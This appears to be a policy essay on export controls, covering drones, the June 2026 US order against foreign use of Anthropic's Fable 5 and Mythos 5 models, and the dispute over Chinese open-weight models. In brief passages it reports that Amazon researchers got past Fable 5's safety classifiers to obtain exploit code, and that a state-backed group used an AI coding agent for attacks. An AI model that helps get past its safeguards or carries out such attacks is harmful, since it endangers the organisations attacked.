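The restrictions on drones began with the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies created in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed Military Systems* explains that the regime included drones because people at the time expected them to become another way to deliver such weapons. The regime now has 35 members and is an informal understanding, so each government makes its own export decisions.

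Its strictest category, Category I, covers any missile or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting these. A drone has to meet both conditions, so one with a payload of 480 kilograms, the advertised figure for China's Wing Loong II, falls outside the category however far it flies.

The American Reaper can carry about 1,700 kilograms and is well inside Category I. A crewed F-16 fighter can carry several times as much, but the regime does not cover crewed aircraft. The United States could therefore sell F-16s to Jordan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) more easily than Reapers. Defenders of the limit worry that if the United States makes an exception for its own drones, it will find it harder to object when Russia makes one for its missiles. A large drone can also fly one way like a cruise missile, perhaps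 carrying chemical weapons.

In 2014 the United States turned down Jordan's request for Predator drones, although Jordan was helping it bomb the Islamic State. The United States offered the UAE only an unarmed version. Jordan bought Chinese CH-4 drones instead, and the UAE bought armed Wing Loongs, which are also Chinese.

### Who obtained armed drones

The fullest count of countries with armed drones is in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann. It reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and that another 18 countries obtained them by 2019. Eleven of those 18 bought them from China, while the United States exported armed drones to just one country in that period. Inkstick's *Unmanned and Uncontrolled* lists six European buyers of American armed drones, but several flew theirs unarmed at first, so the American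 total depends on whether one counts countries that bought the drones or only those that armed them.

For a longer study, *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) assembled data on which countries sought and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They found that a country's type of government mattered, as well as security threats such as terrorism. In their essay, republished by the magazine Majalla, they argue that American restraint unintentionally affected which kinds of countries got armed drones. Few of the countries that bought them from China were democracies.

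The data cannot show what those buyers would have done if the United States had been willing to sell. China would very likely have entered the market anyway, because its drones are cheaper and it asks fewer questions about their use. Some of its customers, such as Myanmar, would not have got American drones under any plausible policy. American refusals probably made the most difference with rich partners like the UAE, which could have afforded Reapers and had asked for American drones first.

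Turkey wanted armed American drones for its war against Kurdish militants, but Congress was unwilling to approve them. Turkey was already developing its own drones, and the refusal strengthened that effort. Its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I limit, and the manufacturer has sold it to more than 30 countries. Turkey made these sales as a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, so the agreement did not stop its members from selling useful armed drones. American companies lost this part of the market for other reasons, including their government's caution and their focus on larger aircraft.

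### Looser rules, slowly

Successive American administrations relaxed the policy. In 2015 the Obama administration agreed to consider sales of armed drones case by case, with conditions on their use. In April 2018 the Trump administration let manufacturers sell armed drones directly to foreign governments, rather than only through the American government. It also began to treat drones that mark targets with lasers as unarmed. Horowitz and Schwartz thought at the time that the effect would depend on how strictly officials applied the new policy.

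In July 2020 the administration decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category. Shortly beforehand, Common Dreams (2020) noted that other American arms-export laws would still apply and that nobody knew which countries would benefit. That caution proved justified when a sale of up to 18 armed drones to the UAE, which the administration approved that November, stalled under President Biden, partly over the UAE's ties to China.

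In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began reviewing requests for large drones much as it reviews requests for crewed military aircraft. The Mitchell Institute, a think tank devoted to air power, had asked Congress in *Modernizing Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Export Policy for Effective Coalition Forces* (2021) to write that change into law. Without such a law, buyers who want a supplier for twenty years still have some reason to keep a Chinese or Turkish alternative.

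### Lost influence and the best drones

An American arms sale usually comes with conditions on use, inspections and years of dependence on American spare parts and training. *Proliferated Drones*, a project of the Center for a New American Security, argues that by not selling drones, the United States gave up the chance to shape how others use them. The Mitchell Institute adds that partners who fly Chinese drones give China intelligence and find it harder to fight alongside American forces.

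In January 2020 a missile killed 26 cadets at a military academy in Tripoli. A BBC investigation concluded that a Chinese-made Wing Loong II drone had fired it, and that the UAE was operating those drones in Libya at the time. If the drone had been a Reaper, the United States could have threatened to withhold parts and support.

It might not have done so. Saudi Arabia and the UAE used American aircraft and bombs in Yemen for years, killing many civilians, and the United States was slow to restrict supplies. It probably lost some influence over drones, but less than its arms manufacturers suggest. That loss is also harder to measure than the satellite industry's losses, because there is no record of the strikes that a cautious supplier would have prevented.

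Critics say that restraint did not even slow the spread of drones. Horowitz (2017) wrote that the missile regime was "not substantially limiting drone proliferation", citing a CNAS report that he had helped to write. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* was more optimistic, pointing out that only Israel, China and perhaps Iran had built advanced armed drones without American help. But it dates from before mid-2016, and buying a drone is much easier than building one. In the decade to early 2021, China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries, according to figures in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. Serbia and Pakistan planned to use their purchases to start their own programmes.

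Export restraint probably kept the most capable drones scarce for several years. The early Chinese exports were much less reliable than American Reapers. Iraq had more than ten Chinese CH-4s, but American inspectors reported in 2019 that only one was fully fit to fly. Jordan put its own CH-4s up for sale that year. A count of countries with armed drones doesn't show this delay, because it includes countries with unreliable CH-4s on the same terms as countries with Reapers.

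Buyers could win battles without the best drones, though. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2s and Israeli drones to destroy Armenian tanks and artillery in Nagorno-Karabakh. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of small drones. Many cost a few hundred dollars and carry only a kilogram or two of explosive, so the Missile Technology Control Regime's 500-kilogram limit doesn't affect them.

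## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreigners use its two newest AI models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later. Some US allies lost a service they had already started using, whereas earlier US refusals to sell armed drones had denied allies something they had asked for but did not yet have.

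### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software.

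Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic what they had found. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Jassy stressed that other companies' models worried him too.

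Accounts of the next day conflict. An official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or take it down, and that Amodei had declined. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Both sides could be telling the truth if the morning's talks were about the bypass and officials first called it a national security threat that afternoon.

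The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. By 10 p.m. both models were offline, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

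Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions, so they and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again, as could Anthropic's foreign employees. He did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government.

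### From exporting weights to exporting answers

Earlier American export controls covered things that cross a border, such as chips or, under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, model weights. In June 2026, foreign users received only answers from Anthropic's models, and the weights stayed under the company's control. To require a licence for this access, the Commerce Department had to treat foreign use of a model as an export of the model.

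Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence and takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department stop exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Nobody had previously used that regulation to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

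For foreigners inside the United States, the order depended on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign person counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But using a model may not count as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security has usually taken "release" to mean handing over something that reveals how the technology works, such as source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers. The bureau doesn't even apply the rule to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct something like the source code from it.

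The bureau's past advice also counts against the order. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, it told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau didn't already have it.

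The department could reply that access to Fable is a kind of release, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on enough of Fable's answers, a process called distillation. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another argument, that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if someone needs it to build a controlled item. That argument would justify requiring a licence for some answers, but Lutnick's order covered the whole model, including uses such as recipes and tax forms. Lawfare called the legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

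On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked about his evidence and whether he had tested other models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that a letter of this kind did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). An American customer with employees in Canada had sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the order a week later.

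The legal question still matters because the same reasoning could apply to almost any American company that sells AI to foreigners over the internet. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which the government was concerned only with models that can produce cyberattack tools.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick gave no details of the threat in his letter. Kessler later denied that the order was a reaction to Jassy's phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

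There was good reason to worry about such models in general. Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack without human help. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's hosted coding agent to attack about thirty organisations, and that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Foreign attackers could not easily get the same abilities elsewhere. In July, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. Kimi K3 never produced an attack that would let an attacker run code of their choice, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

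Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's choice of partners. The government had approved the company's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, many of them overseas. Anthropic then added about 50 more. They included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

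Acting quickly was also defensible. Hosted models are the only kind a government can have withdrawn in an afternoon. If officials thought the bypass might spread and expose banks to attack, losing access for a few weeks was a modest sacrifice to find out whether it would.

But the bypass was weak evidence of danger. Anthropic found that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download, and its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

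It is also unclear why the order treated close allies like adversaries. It cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*, even though the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* suggests that the government may have wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable 5, and used export controls because they were available. That fits the reported demand to fix the model or withdraw it. But the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months over military uses of its models, so foreign governments could not be sure that security was the only motive.

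In the end, the government got a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on standards for future releases. These gains did more to increase the government's leverage over an American developer than to keep anything from foreigners. Kessler told Congress that other companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

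### GPT-5.6 and "export-grade" access

On 26 June, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners whose names it had shared with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for the limit. The company objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT-5.6*. OpenAI released the models more widely in July.

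No law required OpenAI to agree. An executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Spencer Fane's lawyers argue that the letter to Anthropic made this scheme coercive in practice. But this pressure doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decision. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the order against Anthropic.

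Both episodes produced tiers of access, in which approved customers get the full model and others get a weaker version or nothing. Netscape had a similar split in the 1990s between its domestic and export browsers. Between 26 and 30 June, the tiers for Anthropic's new models closely followed nationality: American institutions on the list had Mythos 5, and organisations abroad had neither model. After 1 July most of the world had Fable 5, which resembles an export-grade product, except that most Americans were also limited to it.

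An export-grade AI model would do less harm than export-grade encryption did in some ways. A 40-bit key made every message insecure, but Fable 5 is meant to match Mythos 5 at most work, and only blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The provider can also change the limits for everyone in a day, so the limits need not last fifteen years, as the weak encryption mode did in web servers.

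The order hurts foreign defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models hampered allies' cyber capabilities. Foreign defenders still get some benefit when an American company uses Mythos to fix a widely used program, because the program's foreign users get the fix too. But nobody uses Mythos to fix software that only a Korean bank or a British hospital runs, and attackers can search that software for flaws with whatever tools they have.

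### What allies said, bought and signed

Politicians in allied countries reacted furiously. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called the order "strictly nationalist" in some regards, according to the Grenada Chronicle. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the order showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. Politicians lose nothing by making such statements, and several of the French critics were running for president.

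Actual purchases are harder to find. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt a model built on the technology of Mistral, the French AI company. He also said that the domestic intelligence service had chosen a French company, ChapsVision, to replace the American contractor Palantir. Lecornu linked both decisions to the events of "recent days", but a government could hardly have chosen an intelligence contractor in the four days since the order. The order probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decisions. On 19 June four Canadian companies, including Bell and the AI developer Cohere, announced a deal to build AI infrastructure in Canada, according to Digital Journal's *Bell, Cohere, and partners announce sovereign AI deal* (2026). Here too, the order probably affected the timing more than the decision. Cohere also reported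 a lot of interest from abroad, but that may not lead to contracts.

The European Commission proposed the largest spending plan on 3 June, before the order. It aims for €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services and AI over ten years. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) points out that the Commission had not settled who would pay, and that only about a tenth of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Canada published its own plan a day later, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). Britain has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, but Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug?* concedes that no British model competes with Fable 5. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* reports that 46 countries were putting public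 money into about 135 such projects in 2026.

Formal cooperation had also started earlier. Germany and Canada signed a declaration on AI in February and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In April, Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha agreed a deal. *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) described it as part of a wider movement. Hours before Lutnick's letter, Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) described governments on three continents that were determined not to leave AI to Washington and Beijing. Many of these governments had been asking for access to Mythos.

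By December 2026, two later projects had gone beyond statements. On 30 October, Canada announced that it would join EuroHPC, Europe's shared supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). European governments and private companies also agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab, which would work on frontier models and reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. The lab has over €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It comes closest to a counter-coalition, since several governments are pooling money to build what the leaders have. The June order may well have helped the lab's supporters, but Europe had wanted to depend less on the United States and China since long before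 the order.

Other responses involved cooperation with the United States. In late June, when Fable 5 was still offline or had only just come back, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains that France had at first opposed joining. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* takes this as a sign that middle powers still fall back on American schemes when they have none of their own. In November, Canada and other countries signed a declaration on AI safety with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026).

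Some of the urgency faded. British and European requests for an exemption lost most of their purpose once Fable 5 returned. During the shutdown, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, had called for the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Canada's entry into EuroHPC achieves a small part of that. Governments rarely announce that they have lost interest in an idea, so other proposals may have been dropped without public notice.

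### Did users switch to Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) make the boldest claim of blowback in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as a frontier model that export controls could not take away. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the timing was deliberate.

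The marketing may not have been a coincidence, but Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day. Developers need weeks or months to train and test a large model, so GLM-5.2 must have been nearly ready when Lutnick signed his letter. At most, the order brought the release forward by a few days. Rio's project was easier because it started from an existing model, but two days is still very little time for a city government to choose, adapt and publish a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention K2-Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen, but it came out in 2025, before the order.

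Their other evidence is that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent in 2026. These two figures have different denominators. The 2 percent is a share of all tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, whereas the 61 percent is a share of usage among the top models only. If the top models carried half of all traffic, for example, the Chinese ones among them would account for

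0.61 × 0.5 = about 31 percent of the total.

Less popular Chinese models would add to this, so the true share could be well above 31 percent or somewhat below 61. The growth is real and large either way, but these two numbers are not enough to measure it.

OpenRouter's figures also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic. Counting tokens favours cheap models, because people use them for bulk work that would cost too much on expensive ones. A company that spends $1,000 on an American model and $100 on a Chinese one may well send more text to the Chinese one.

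The timing is the biggest problem for the claim. Graylin and Rosenwasser published their article on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of the rise over eighteen months must have come before it. Price and quality are much more likely explanations. Finding an effect of the order would require weekly figures showing whether customers outside the United States switched after 12 June and went back after 1 July. Few people had much to switch from, since Fable 5 had been available for less than four days and Anthropic's older models still worked. A customer who uses a Chinese model through OpenRouter also still depends on an American company.

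The order may gradually lead businesses to arrange backup models. Spencer Fane's lawyers now advise companies to ask suppliers to prove they could switch to another model if a government withdrew the one they use. The backup could be American, European or Chinese.

### Bargaining for access

Many governments may conclude that they should negotiate with Washington, because they cannot afford to match it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. At that rate, a laboratory that could just afford to match this year's best model would need 4 to 12 times as much money to match the best one two years later. The new European laboratory's first billion euros will not cover much of that growing cost. In June, Mistral was reportedly trying to raise $3.5 billion, shortly after Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round.

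Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development*, a memo from European and Canadian research institutes, argues that a coalition of countries could still afford to develop advanced AI, but that "the window is closing". It cites DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that got close to the frontier for much less money. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, doubts that Europe needs to join the race if its models would be only a few percentage points worse. Her view is reasonable for most office work, but less so for cyber defence, where the best model may find a flaw that the second best misses.

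Woodward and Rogoyski list negotiated guarantees of access as the first remedy, then running models on domestic computers, keeping open-weight models as a fallback and pooling capacity with neighbours. European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme during the shutdown, but the United States made no commitment, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. Such a scheme could work like the exemption of 26 June, with a list of approved foreign organisations that need no licence. A stronger version might promise allies a few weeks' notice before a cut-off, or let their cyber defence agencies keep access while the United States investigated a problem.

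Allies would have good reason to doubt any of this. Lutnick's letter of 30 June reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, and gave no criteria, notice period or right of appeal. The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, as it did in its agreement with Europe on GPS and Galileo, and national security was the reason for the June order. American officials could say that they had never cut an ally off from GPS, but the June order had already cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

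The GPS promise became convincing only when the government bought satellites that could not blur the civilian signal. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a copy of the weights in an allied country, on computers the ally controls. Even that would not remove the legal risk, because Lutnick's order also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The ally would have to be willing to keep running the model against American orders, and Washington and Anthropic would have to accept a greater risk of theft.

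A weaker guarantee could still be worth having. The June order angered allies, disrupted American customers and drew criticism from both parties in Congress, and the US government withdrew it within three weeks. A written promise would make it politically harder to issue another such order, and a notice period would give a hospital or a bank time to move to another model. Foreign governments could accept such a promise and keep an open-weight model ready in case the United States broke it.

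## The 2026 dispute over banning Chinese open-weight models

After the June order against Anthropic, a Chinese open-weight model running on a company's own computers was an obvious choice for a backup that no government could switch off. A month later, American officials were considering restrictions on those models too. By December 2026, they had kept some Chinese models out of government systems but had not banned private companies from using them. The dispute was partly about security and partly about whether a ban would let a few American companies charge more.

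### From Kimi K3 to the open letters

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the Trump administration were reviving plans that would amount to a ban.

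Officials had considered four such measures in 2025. The Commerce Department could have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese models, or put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Security agencies could have published a warning. The White House could have ordered American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and pay for any breach. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four measures, but some of those opponents had since left the government.

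On 22 July nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, through a new group called the Little Tech Association. Their letter said that American leadership requires both excellent American open-weight models and continued access to those "already available worldwide", and asked for targeted safeguards (HSToday, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*). *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports their warning that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies making this forecast want to keep a cheap supply of models, and many of them could move to American or European open models at some cost.

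The same week, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Fable 5 had been online for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out, so Moonshot could have copied from it only late in development, which limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

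The open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories at first. It argues that open weights let organisations choose a cheaper model for routine work, avoid dependence on one provider and keep control of their data. It also says that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find faults in a model they can inspect. NVIDIA and the other signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but oppose prohibition as a response.

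The letter never mentions China. Someone who wanted the government to promote American open models and ban Chinese ones could have agreed with most of it. This helped make the coalition broad, but it also means the letter says little about the proposal that prompted it, which the startups addressed directly.

### What the signatories stood to gain

The first 25 signatories had several kinds of commercial interest, and some companies had more than one.

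| Main interest | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Selling chips, servers or computing services | Dell, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Telnyx |
| Publishing open models | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral, Reflection |
| Building products on models, often other companies' | Box, CrowdStrike, Mariana Minerals, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow |
| Investing in startups or lobbying for them | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
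| Distributing, testing or supporting open models and software | Arena, Hugging Face, Linux Foundation, Mozilla |

The Linux Foundation and Mozilla are non-profits, but both rely on money from technology companies. Meta's position had become more complicated after it released its first closed model in April. Y Combinator, which funds hundreds of young companies a year, also signed the startups' letter, as did Proton, a privacy company whose AI assistant runs on open models.

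Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

OpenAI's signature is surprising given a New York Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta reportedly feared that the two companies, which were both planning to go public, would use the government to lock in their position. The Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright at the time. OpenAI, which publishes some open weights, told the newspaper that open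 and closed models both have a role.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. One of Axios' anonymous sources had said that leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models every three to five months. Both statements could be true, since the source did not name the laboratories and a company can seek restrictions on its Chinese rivals without asking for a ban.

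Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not affect that risk, and the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory never publishes. He also fears that criminals or terrorists will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The ban would not stop them either, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

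He asked for three other measures: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The first two would slow down Chinese companies that sell a cheap alternative to Anthropic's products, so Anthropic would gain commercially from them. That doesn't make them bad security policy, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in the dispute, as did the companies that signed the letter.

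Mandatory testing could turn into a ban on the strongest open weights. If an open and a closed model had the same dangerous ability, the closed model might pass because its provider can screen requests and close accounts. The open model might fail because testers would have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Amodei wants tests to settle this rather than a rule made in advance, and he mentions research on making open models safer. He also accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. The Just Security article suggests applying it without China's agreement by letting only models that pass be sold in the American market. A Chinese model that failed would then be banned from that market.

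Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights expand access and strengthen competition for some uses, but disagreed that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might create a dangerous virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. The signatories' examples come mostly from software, where a defender can fix a flaw in days, so both sides could be right about their own field.

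### What a ban could reach

Hosting companies are the easiest private target, because most businesses that use a model as large as Kimi K3 rent the hardware to run it. If an order made hosts liable for security failures, American cloud companies would probably drop the largest Chinese models even without a formal ban, since few hosts could guarantee that a model contains no hidden flaw.

The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans may send to a company, though Axios describes a listing as effectively cutting off American access. Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and also trades as Z.ai, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its published weights. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology and would scare off cautious customers. Officials also discussed banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese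 developers, but those companies could still run the published weights without signing a contract with Moonshot.

Large companies would mostly obey a direct ban on use, although they might not know that it applied to them. A developer can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into another product. Cursor, an American coding service, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, according to a news report on Slashdot. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 people had published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A ban on only the original models would be easy to avoid, but extending it to all derived models would require companies to trace the origins of the models in software they bought from others.

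A ban could not practically remove copies that people have already downloaded. Officials could search a bank's servers but not every private computer, and they have no authority over a server in Singapore. The startups argued in their letter that an American ban would not stop the models from spreading elsewhere.

A ban would also face a legal obstacle, because the government would probably base it on emergency economic powers, which do not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly for that reason. Developers could argue that published weights are informational materials too, though no court seems to have decided whether they are.

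The best argument for acting anyway is the risk of becoming dependent on Chinese models. In November, two committees of the House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecom equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees argue that AI models are harder to trace than equipment on a tower, and that ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave. Restricting new uses in power grids or hospitals now would cost much less than replacing the models later.

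The comparison with Huawei is limited, however, because a carrier needs its supplier for repairs and updates, while a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer disappears. The company depends on China only for the next version, and it can usually switch to another developer's model instead. Hidden flaws are a more serious concern, but they are a stronger reason to keep untested models out of sensitive systems than to ban them from low-risk tasks such as sorting restaurant reviews.

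### What Washington had adopted by December 2026

The government restricted its own purchases most. The defence budget law of December 2025 had already barred the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer or companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Contractors may not use such systems either, though the defence secretary can grant exceptions for purposes such as research, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their systems, as the Select Committee on the CCP announced in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

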